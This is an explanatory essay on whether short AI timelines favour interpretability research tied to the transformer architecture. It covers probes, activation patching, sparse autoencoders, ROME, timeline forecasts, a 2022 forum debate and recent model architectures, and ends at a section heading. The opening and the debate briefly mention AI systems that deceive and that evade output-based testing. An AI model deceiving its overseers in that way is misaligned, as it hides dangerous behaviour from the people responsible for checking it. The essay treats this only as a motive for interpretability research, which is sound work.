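# How AI timelines change the value of interpretability research tied to one architecture

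## Transformers, interpretability methods and AI timelines

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its behaviour internally. Researchers record the numbers that pass through a network and try to work out what they represent and how the network turns its input into its output. Many hope to make AI safer by detecting deception and other dangerous behaviour that tests of a system's outputs would miss.

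Most of the networks that interpretability researchers study today are transformers. The transformer is an architecture, meaning the fixed plan of a network's parts and connections, as distinct from its trained weights, data and training method. The systems that worry safety researchers most do not exist yet, and nobody knows whether they will be transformers. They probably will be if they arrive soon but may well not be if they arrive late, so the value of research on transformers depends partly on when those systems arrive.

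### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each position in the text keeps its own vector from then on, and every later part of the network reads from these vectors and adds its result to them. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream.

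Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it can attend to, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. In the text "The capital of France is", a head at "is" can put most of its weight on "France", which brings information about the country to the position where the model predicts the city.

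Feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons, process the vector at each position separately. They expand it into a wider vector, apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry and compress the result back to the original width. These layers often retrieve facts, such as the name of the French capital.

Leaving out a normalisation step, one full layer of a transformer does this to the stream *h*:

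*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + FeedForward(*h′*)

The residual stream equals the original token vectors plus everything that the attention heads and feed-forward layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, gives this additive form as one reason why transformers suit mechanistic analysis. Because each head's output is a separate term in the sum, a researcher can ask how much a single head contributed to an answer.

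The term "transformer-like" covers any network that consists mainly of attention and feed-forward layers around a shared residual stream. This includes Meta's Llama 3, in which groups of attention heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3, which uses feed-forward layers that contain many "experts", only a few of which run on any given token. The term excludes pure state space models, which carry past context in a fixed-size state instead of attending to every earlier token.

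### The basic methods

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Suppose a researcher records the residual stream at layer 12 for a thousand sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present, and fits a logistic regression to tell them apart. If the regression classifies new sentences correctly, layer 12 contains information about tense. An ordinary probe cannot show whether the model uses that information.

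Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses a piece of information. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and, partway through, overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information the answer depends on. Repeating the swap across layers and positions shows where the information travels.

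Such maps help researchers find circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. The best-known example uses two attention heads to continue a repeated pattern. If "Zelda Quint" appears in a text and "Zelda" appears again later, the model should predict "Quint". One head marks each position with the token just before it. The other, called an induction head, searches for a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position, "Quint".

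Single neurons have proved hard to use as units for this kind of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can give each feature one of these directions with only slight interference. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

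If features do overlap in this way, researchers need to separate them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. As an illustration with made-up figures, an SAE with a dictionary of 100,000 directions might rewrite a vector of 4,000 numbers recorded at the word "Tower" as a weighted sum of 40 directions, including one that is active on landmarks and another on Paris. Barez and colleagues caution that many features found this way may be illusory or have no causal effect on what the model does.

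A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, they can average the activations over requests that the model refuses and subtract the average over requests that it answers. Adding the difference to the activations while the model processes a harmless request may make it refuse. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream could push chat models towards or away from refusal. That direction may not fully explain refusal, because a model may also represent it in other places and in other forms.

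### How much the work depends on the architecture

Nearly all of this output depends partly, but not wholly, on the transformer. It can be sorted into five kinds: results about one model, tools built for transformer parts, general methods, general hypotheses, and skills and software.

An interpretability result can be specific to one trained model rather than its architecture. For example, it might list the attention heads that continue repeated patterns in that model. If the same transformer is retrained from a different random initialization, different heads may do this, so the list can become outdated even when the architecture hasn't changed. Similarly, an intervention that steers one model well may fail on another.

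Tools built for transformer parts stay useful longer because they work on any network with those parts. For example, a program that displays which earlier tokens each head attends to is useful for many transformers, but not for a network without attention.

General methods depend less on the details of an architecture. Probing and patching only need activations that a researcher can read or overwrite, which nearly every neural network has. Some of these methods also predate the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. Researchers were probing for sentence length and syntax in the mid-2010s, and SAEs descend from work on sparse coding in the 1990s. These ideas have therefore carried over from one architecture to another once, but that doesn't mean any particular finding would.

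The superposition hypothesis is general and does not refer to attention, but it still depends somewhat on a model's design. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a consequence of architectures that permit it, and report attempts to limit it by forcing weights or activations to be sparse. If developers widely adopted such a design, the hypothesis would describe their systems less well, and there would be less superposition for SAEs to untangle.

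Researchers' skills outlast their software when the architecture changes. Someone who has learned to tell a real feature from an artefact keeps that skill, but code that refers to "layer 12, head 3" needs rewriting.

A single research project can contain several of these kinds. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a technique for changing one fact in a language model so that, for instance, it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. To find where the model stored the fact, they first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with noise added to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model lost the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token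 of the subject's name. ROME treats a weight matrix in one such layer as a store of keys and values. It adds a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector, chosen so that the key for "Eiffel Tower" retrieves the new location while other keys retrieve nearly what they did before.

As published, ROME applies to transformers because it edits a matrix in a transformer's feed-forward layer. Its two underlying methods are more general: causal tracing requires only activations that can be corrupted and restored, and rank-one editing requires only a weight matrix that stores associations. A change of architecture could therefore make the ROME procedure obsolete but leave both methods usable, though researchers would still have to find where the new network stores facts, if it stores them in any one place. Even finding that place might not be enough, because correctly locating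 a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

Researchers sometimes call methods that work across designs "model-agnostic", but they disagree about what the term means. In one usage it covers only black-box methods, which treat the network as a function from inputs to outputs and need no access to activations or gradients. Some alignment researchers object that a method doesn't have to ignore a network's internals to work on many networks, and they expect alignment to need methods that use those internals and still generalise. The counterargument is that anyone who looks inside a network expects to find something specific there, so their approach is no longer agnostic.

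One can describe any network as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, but hardly anything useful follows from a description that broad. A method that looks inside a network has to assume some structure, and what matters is how many future architectures will share that structure. "Architecture-general" work is meant to apply to many architectures with little change, whether or not it treats the network as a black box. "Architecture-specific" work depends on parts that only one family of architectures has.

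### Current forecasts

In this field, a timeline is the time from now until transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Short timelines are under about five years, and long ones are over about fifteen. Few forecasters predict the arrival of transformative AI itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists several other events that people may have in mind, including the first system with a given ability, the first large physical effects, the automation of AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. These events could happen years apart.

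The forecasts in the table come from three sources. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its latest figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, between 1,800 and 1,900 people have answered each of the two questions below. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers the panel of AI experts. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its median date are as reported by Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade such forecasts.

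| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
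| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | Median 3 September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) | None |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | First general AI | Median 8 November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AGI: beats the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

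The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, covered an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their dates slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and admitted a serious weakness in their method. They had been extrapolating the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, without knowing what length would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

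The large shift came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Their main model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. A simpler projection gave July or September 2027, and a trend in self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on figures from or about a single company. The group also published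 in haste and said there might be modelling errors, though it thought these very unlikely to change the broad conclusion. Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The Metaculus median for weakly general AI stood at 23 June 2028 in June, so it had moved more than nine months earlier in about four months. Such forecasts depend heavily on the question's criteria. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, lists a Turing test, robotics, and benchmarks of knowledge and programming as typical criteria. A robotics requirement could delay the date of "general AI" until well after AI had taken over most AI research, which doesn't require robots. Some forecasters give no criteria. As Lee points out, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining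 AGI.

Different definitions account for only part of the spread. Cost aside, Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a harder target than the expert panel's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a roughly even chance of arriving before 2028, while the median panellist expects AGI in 2050, even assuming it comes this century. The two forecasts disagree by more than twenty years. Some of that gap may be due to timing, since the survey closed six months before the November update and its respondents could not have considered METR's estimate.

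Recent track records give some support to the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow, even though he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His scores are a good reason to give the panel's 2050 date somewhat less weight, but they are a poorer guide to how much less, because someone can underestimate the next 18 months of progress and still be right that the last steps to AGI will take decades.

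## The argument that short timelines favour transformer-specific work

Some safety researchers think that forecasts like these should affect which interpretability projects people choose. Suppose a funder can pay for either a detailed study of attention heads in current language models or a method meant to work on any neural network. The case for choosing the attention heads if transformative AI is close, and the general method if it is far off, has four premises:

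1. If timelines are short, the first transformative systems will probably be transformer-like.
2. If those systems are transformer-like, current findings about transformers will apply to them, and it will hardly matter whether the findings transfer to other architectures.
3. If timelines are long, the architecture will probably have changed by the time transformative AI arrives.
4. If the architecture has changed, current findings will have lost much of their value.

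Conclusion: architecture-specific work is worth less the longer the timeline.

Premises 1 and 3 concern persistence, the probability that the first transformative systems will be transformer-like, given when they arrive. Premises 2 and 4 concern how useful today's findings will be on whatever systems developers build. The argument needs both pairs. Persistence would not matter if findings transferred perfectly to every architecture. And if each new transformer made earlier findings useless, architecture-specific work would do little good however soon transformative AI arrived.

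Future transformers may work differently inside from the smaller ones researchers have studied most closely, so Premise 2 may be false even though it sounds almost true by definition. When the podcast host Filan (2023) asked the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda whether findings would hold at larger scales, Nanda called it an empirical question on which there was little data.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. They compare timelines under five years with timelines over fifteen and leave out the decade in between, when persistence could fall steadily or drop suddenly as one successor takes over. They also leave out everything else that varies with timeline length. For example, a long timeline gives researchers more years to finish their work, which could raise its value even as persistence falls.

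The idea that research can come too early is older than the transformer. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord examined how the value of work on existential risk depends on when people do it, and found that some work is worth more early and some is worth more late. One effect he considered was nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant problems less clearly, so work that depends on the details of a distant threat may be misdirected.

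### The exchange between Wentworth, Paleka and Jermyn

Much of the argument appeared in the comments on *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, an August 2022 forum post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth claimed that AGI's arrival date should rarely affect what alignment researchers work on. He estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best idea available at any given time would take about 18 months. He thought the true figure was probably under six months, but allowed for people's habit of underestimating how long projects take. If AI takeoff is more than 18 months away, he argued, researchers should improve their basic understanding and look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. He put the threshold for recruitment and training at about five years, because a brilliant newcomer may need three to five years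 of study before making important progress.

Daniel Paleka replied that the date is strongly correlated with whether the first dangerous models will look like current ones, which does matter. He was comparing timelines of under 10 years with timelines of 10 to 30 years. He wrote that interpretability methods that work on transformers might fail completely on another architecture, for reasons unrelated to deception. In his view, the only Anthropic interpretability results from 2022 with a chance of generalising were the superposition hypothesis and the related discussion of SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

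Wentworth agreed that it was highly relevant whether roughly the current architectures would take off first. He even thought work on timelines was useful mainly for gathering evidence on this. But he considered this separate from the question of dates, and thought most people who forecast dates would do more good by asking about the architecture directly.

Adam Jermyn defended the date of AGI as a useful input because he expected AGI to look something like today's transformers if timelines are short, while longer timelines might leave time for new architectures to be invented. Wentworth replied that the correlation seemed real but the causation ran the other way, since the architecture that takes off first influences the date. He said he would probably accept a narrower argument, that how long the current architecture would take to reach AGI if nothing superseded it helps determine which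 architecture gets there first.

Jermyn accepted the narrower argument but offered a counterexample in support of the broader one. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips, his timeline would become much longer, for a reason unrelated to which architecture he had expected to succeed. The longer wait would give researchers time to discover designs that are more efficient in theory but far from practical today, so he would move strongly away from expecting deep learning.

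Suppose, using made-up figures, that transformers would need 4 years to reach transformative AI and a rival architecture would need 12. Transformers would get there first, in 4 years. If they needed 20 years instead, the rival would get there first, in 12. The shorter time determines both the arrival date and the architecture, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. A chip shortage might raise the transformers' time from 4 years to 40, and the rival's from 12 to 25 if it needs fewer chips. Transformative AI would then arrive in 25 years instead of 4, and it would use the rival architecture. A long ban on large training runs could have a similar effect if research on new designs continued. Jermyn was therefore right that news about the date can change which architecture one should expect, even when the news isn't about architectures.

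Part of the disagreement was about which research is worth doing. Elsewhere in the thread, Wentworth said that important foundational progress mostly comes from solving subproblems that hold back many approaches. Anyone who believes this will prefer architecture-general work under almost any timeline, so learning that transformers will probably persist would seldom change their plans. Paleka's correlation matters more to people who think architecture-specific work could be the best choice in some futures.

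The 18-month threshold is also easier to meet than it was in 2022, when Wentworth said that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that takeoff would not come within 18 months. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a roughly even chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI in less than 14 months. Anyone who accepts that forecast has reason, even by Wentworth's rule, to ask which existing ideas are ready for use.

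### Why a correlation can guide the choice

Some decisions depend on what causes what, and others only on what is likely to happen. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two decisions about rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is.

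A funder choosing between interpretability projects mostly wants to know which architecture to prepare for and isn't trying to influence which one people build. Interpretability research may slightly affect that choice, though. Nanda told Filan, for example, that induction heads, which his team at Anthropic had studied in transformers, might have inspired a competing architecture. A single grant is unlikely to have much effect of this kind.

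The following illustration uses made-up probabilities. Suppose a researcher is 60% confident that transformers suffice for transformative AI. If they do suffice, transformative AI has a 0.7 probability of arriving within five years. If they don't, the probability is only 0.1. Calling arrival within five years "early" and any later arrival "late", Bayes' rule gives:

P(suffice | early) = (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.42 / 0.46 ≈ 91%

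P(suffice | late) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.54 ≈ 33%

The calculation uses only the difference between 0.7 and 0.1, and doesn't assume that the date causes the architecture. If other architectures were just as likely as transformers to produce transformative AI within five years, we would learn nothing from the date about which one had done it.

These percentages are upper limits on the chance that transformers persist until transformative AI arrives, because something cheaper could replace them first even if they would have sufficed. The figure for late arrival is probably the more inflated one, since a longer wait leaves more time for a replacement.

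The most disputable assumption is the 0.1 chance of early arrival if transformers do not suffice. Commenters discussed a similar question under Brundage's *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). One was confident that if AGI arrived within ten years, it would come from the current deep learning paradigm. Another asked whether any argument for such a short timeline did not rely on that assumption. The first suggested that AGI could come from a sudden insight, reasoning that a much better learning algorithm must exist because the human brain learns from far less data than current systems. The commenter added that one supercomputer could already perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, against an estimated 10¹⁶ for the brain. But the commenter gave no more than a 15% chance that AGI would ever come about this way, and thought that a new idea would need at least three to five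 years to gain recognition and be scaled up.

A delay that long would use up most of a five-year timeline, which supports a low figure, but AI systems that automate research could shorten the delay. The commenter was also talking about deep learning as a whole, which includes state space models and many other alternatives to the transformer. Confidence that AGI will come from deep learning therefore supports premise 1 less than it first appears to.

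A reply to Wentworth, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, gives a reason to raise the 0.1. Its author expected ordinary progress to take about 15 years from 2022, and thought a successor to the transformer would become more likely towards the end of that period. But the author also saw roughly a 5% chance that some AI would begin improving itself explosively within five years, and perhaps a further 10% over the following five. That AI might have an architecture safety researchers had hardly studied, such as one modelled on the human brain. If so, some of the earliest possible arrivals would not involve transformers.

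How strongly an early date favours transformer-specific work therefore depends on the reasons for expecting it. Lifland and colleagues reached their early dates largely by extrapolating the progress of current systems, so someone convinced by them should expect the first advanced AI to be a close descendant of those systems. Someone who expects an unforeseen breakthrough to bring advanced AI early has much less reason to expect a transformer.

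### When the date stops being informative

Wentworth's advice to ask about architecture directly is still useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains the underlying idea with a barometer. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, since a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Someone who already knows the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. If the barometer is broken and doesn't fall, the storm is just as likely. Philosophers say that the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm.

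Direct evidence about architecture can do the same to the arrival date. The table uses the illustration's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 and varies only the researcher's initial confidence that transformers suffice.

| Confidence before learning the date | After learning that arrival is early | After learning that arrival is late |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 4% |
| 60% | 91% | 33% |
| 95% | 99% | 86% |
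| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the researcher is 60% confident in transformers, the difference between early and late arrival is 58 percentage points. If good evidence raises that confidence to 95%, the difference shrinks to 13 points, and at certainty it disappears. Moderate evidence against transformers has less effect, since the difference is still 40 points at 10% confidence.

Even if researchers were certain that transformers suffice for advanced AI, its arrival date would still help predict whether transformers will remain in use, since developers might replace an adequate architecture over twenty years but would have less opportunity to do so over three. The date would be completely uninformative only if researchers knew which architecture will reach advanced AI first, and nobody knows that. For now, they can look at what companies are training and how well rival designs perform at scale,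 and use the date to help with the remaining uncertainty.

There are practical reasons to keep using timelines. The commenter under Brundage's post who discussed flashes of insight agreed that people should probably forecast directly how AI will be developed, but noted that timelines may be easier to formalise. A forecast that gives only a date also reveals much less than a public discussion of architecture. Thane Ruthenis warned under Wentworth's post that arguments about which architecture will take off first can also serve as suggestions for improving existing ones, especially if experiments support them.

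### Absolute value, relative value and funding

People who accept the argument may mean any of three things: that architecture-specific work does less good in absolute terms as the timeline lengthens, that it does less good only relative to architecture-general work, or that someone who expects short timelines should fund architecture-specific work. Each claim can be true when another is false, as the made-up values below show.

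| Situation | Type of work | Value if arrival is early | Value if arrival is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra years let researchers finish more | Architecture-specific | 6 | 8 |
| Extra years let researchers finish more | Architecture-general | 2 | 16 |
| A larger field would later redo half the work anyway | Architecture-specific | 6 | 3 |
| A larger field would later redo half the work anyway | Architecture-general | 2 | 1 |

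If extra years let researchers finish more, architecture-specific work does more good when advanced AI arrives late than when it arrives early. General work gains even more, so the specific work falls from three times the value of general work to half of it. If a larger field would later redo half of today's work anyway, both kinds of work lose half their value, and the specific work is still worth three times as much as the general work.

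The four premises support the claim about relative value best, because anything that helps or harms both kinds of work equally does not affect the comparison. The claim about absolute value also requires assuming that no other effect of a long wait makes up for the loss of persistence.

Even the claim about relative value depends on how much general work could achieve in a short timeline. Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that it may achieve more than people assume, because future AI researchers could take over agendas that humans had no time to finish, and would need less guidance if humans had already made some progress. His main example was agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they should reason. He contrasted it with the interpretability of language models, which he thought more likely to have short-term uses. If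 Nesov is right, short timelines still favour transformer-specific work, but by less. One commenter replied that short timelines would still probably cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. Neither had data, and Nesov's argument also assumes that people could trust the AI systems doing the research.

The claim about funding is the hardest to establish. Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued that most of the actions AI calls for are the same across a reasonable range of timelines, and differ only at extremes such as one year or a hundred years. He was mainly thinking of policy. The commenter who suggested a flash of insight agreed with much of this but said that better timelines would help with choosing technical problems, and guessed that the same was true for 25–50% of safety researchers. With five years left, the commenter would scale up the best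 existing approaches. With ten, they would look for conceptual progress to scale up later, and with twenty they would put more effort into building the field.

In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues that a plan is probably too fragile if it depends on every small change in the forecasts. That is a good reason to avoid a project that would be worth funding with five years left but not with seven. It is a weaker reason to ignore a difference as large as that between 2028 and 2050 when choosing projects.

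Even with a short timeline, a funder should compare transformer-specific work with everything else the money could buy. In the table, this work is worth 6 if transformative AI arrives early. If the same grant could produce a value of 10 by paying for better tests of dangerous behaviour, the funder should pay for the tests, even though the transformer-specific work is worth three times as much as the general work.

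The funder also doesn't know when AGI will arrive and has to consider how likely it is to come early. A commenter under Brundage's post pointed out that doubling the probability of AGI within ten years can justify spending twice as much on the same result, if that result is useful only in that period. A funder who raises their probability of early arrival from 20% to 40% should therefore double their estimate of such a project's value, though the alternatives may still be worth more.

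The value of transformer-specific work depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. The research organisation Forethought notes in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* that work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community, which could move on to other problems if transformative AI takes longer. Researchers keep their skills when the architecture changes, so a grant for transformer-specific work can keep some of its value even if its findings become obsolete.

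## How likely transformers are to persist until transformative AI

Premises 1 and 3 are forecasts of persistence, and both depend on how far a design can change and still count as a transformer. The original 2017 transformer was a translation system with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that generated the translation. Developers of language models soon dropped the encoder and have since changed nearly every remaining part.

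### What counts as a change

Many of the changes aim to reduce the computation and memory that attention needs. In the original design, a text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons between queries and keys. The model also has to keep the keys and values of every earlier token in memory while it writes, in a store called the KV cache.

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons, for example by limiting each position to a sliding window of recent tokens or to earlier tokens selected by a small scoring network. The layer still looks up individual tokens or short runs of them, much as the original attention layer did.

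Linear attention does away with the store. It keeps one matrix *S* of fixed size and adds each new token's key *k* and value *v* to it:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

Multiplying *S* by a query returns a blend of the values whose keys resemble that query. The cost per token stops growing with the length of the text, but the matrix has limited room and its contents begin to interfere with one another. Several recent designs therefore use the delta rule, which checks what the matrix already returns for the new key and writes only the correction:

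*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ(*v*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ

Here *β* sets the strength of the update. State space models such as Mamba also update a fixed-size state at every token, although the idea comes from control theory. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of alternatives to the transformer, groups them with other recurrent models and gives them a separate section only because they are so prominent in current research.

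The table lists the main departures from the 2017 design, roughly from the smallest to the largest.

| Change | What differs | What usually stays |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | A router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks | Attention and the residual stream |
| Sparse attention | Each position looks at only some earlier tokens | Lookup of stored tokens, and all other parts |
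| Linear attention in most layers | A fixed-size matrix replaces the stored keys and values | Queries, keys and values, feed-forward layers, the residual stream |
| Hybrids of attention and state space layers | Mamba-style layers do most of the mixing between tokens | The residual stream and a few attention layers |
| Diffusion language models | The model refines a noisy draft of a passage instead of writing one token after another | Often every layer |
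| Reasoning in hidden states | The model passes vectors back to itself instead of writing out its reasoning | Often every layer, run in a loop |
| Weights that keep learning | Part of the network changes while people use it | Varies |

Diffusion, hidden reasoning and continued learning change how a network runs or learns, so a model could adopt any of them and keep ordinary transformer layers. They come last because they violate assumptions most analysis relies on. For example, if the weights change during use, a study of the released weights no longer describes the system people are talking to.

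Models that use linear attention in most of their layers are hard to classify. A transformer-like network has to consist mainly of attention and feed-forward layers, but people disagree about whether linear attention qualifies. Under the rules of *Will the first AGI be a transformer?*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, a model qualifies if attention layers do most of the mixing between tokens. Linear attention counts under these rules, but Mamba does not. This distinction is hard to defend technically, since linear attention and Mamba layers compute very similar things.

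A model is "transformer-like" in the strict sense if most of the layers that mix information between tokens do so by looking up stored tokens. The broad sense also counts linear attention layers. Models built mostly from Mamba layers fit neither sense, though this is largely a matter of convention.

### The record since 2017

For most of the transformer's history, the leading models counted as transformers whichever definition one chose. Sebastian Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* how similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are in structure to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In between, developers had changed how models encode token order, let groups of attention heads share keys and values, and replaced the activation function.

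Fichtl and colleagues documented this dominance in October 2025. For frontier models, they relied on the leaderboards of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous models. On 2 October 2025, no model in the top ten was publicly known to be a hybrid or to use a sub-quadratic design, one whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. Only one such model, MiniMax-Text-01, had reached a top thirty, and only for web development. Dubach's blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* describes the finding too broadly, saying that Fichtl and colleagues checked the top ten models on every major benchmark and found no non-transformers.

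In the final version of the survey, by contrast, several open models that mix sparse and global attention had reached the top five for web development and the top twenty for text by 13 May 2026. Fichtl and colleagues call these models hybrids, but the models are still transformers in the strict sense because both kinds of layer look up stored tokens.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI made a larger departure in July 2026 when it released Kimi K3. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention based on the delta rule, and only 24 attend to the full context. K3 is therefore transformer-like only in the broad sense, though the news article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists it as a mixture-of-experts transformer.

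K3 is also close to the best models. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it very near the frontier at release. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report, ranks it tenth for code and sixteenth overall on Arena in mid-October. It was 22 points behind the leader for code, and Arena treats scores within the margin of error as ties. A year after Fichtl and colleagues checked, one of Arena's top-ten lists included a model that mostly uses linear attention.

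The next table sorts some open models by the two senses. The details come from Raschka's notes and his *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026), Fichtl and colleagues, DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), which studies twelve hybrid models with up to 397 billion parameters.

| Model | How it mixes information between tokens | Strict sense | Broad sense |
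|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sliding windows in every layer, plus sparse attention in all but two | Yes | Yes |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | Sliding-window and global attention | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Local and global attention | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Three linear-attention layers to each full-attention layer | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 linear-attention layers and 24 sparse-attention layers | No | Yes |
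| Zamba2 7B | Mostly Mamba-2, with attention in 13 of 81 layer positions | No | No |

Other open models have designs similar to those of Qwen3.5 and Kimi. In *Attention mechanism distribution*, Raschka counts 15 open models that combine linear attention or similar layers with ordinary attention, and another 7 with Mamba-style or related recurrent layers. No model built purely from state space layers has come near the top of the rankings.

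Developers are revising the residual stream too. In K3, each layer reads a weighted mixture of the outputs of earlier parts of the network instead of their plain sum. Raschka reports that this improves performance slightly but consistently and raises training cost by about 4%. DeepSeek-V4 widened the residual path instead, and GLM-5.3-Flash has four parallel streams. These changes may matter more to interpretability than some changes to attention, because they complicate the stream's convenient additive form.

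DeepSeek calls DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a Transformer, which shows how broadly the term can be applied. The model's 40 layers form a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder, its feed-forward layers are mixtures of experts, and it has a separate lookup memory with 196 billion parameters. DeepSeek also trained its sparse attention from scratch, without a phase of ordinary dense attention.

None of this shows which architectures the leading closed models use. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI made all nine models ranked above K3 for code in October, and they do not publish full designs for their flagships. These companies may have moved more or less far from the 2017 design than Moonshot has. Any estimate of how likely transformers are to persist therefore extrapolates from open models to the closed ones that most forecasters with short timelines expect to become transformative.

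### Failed predictions and an unsettled wager

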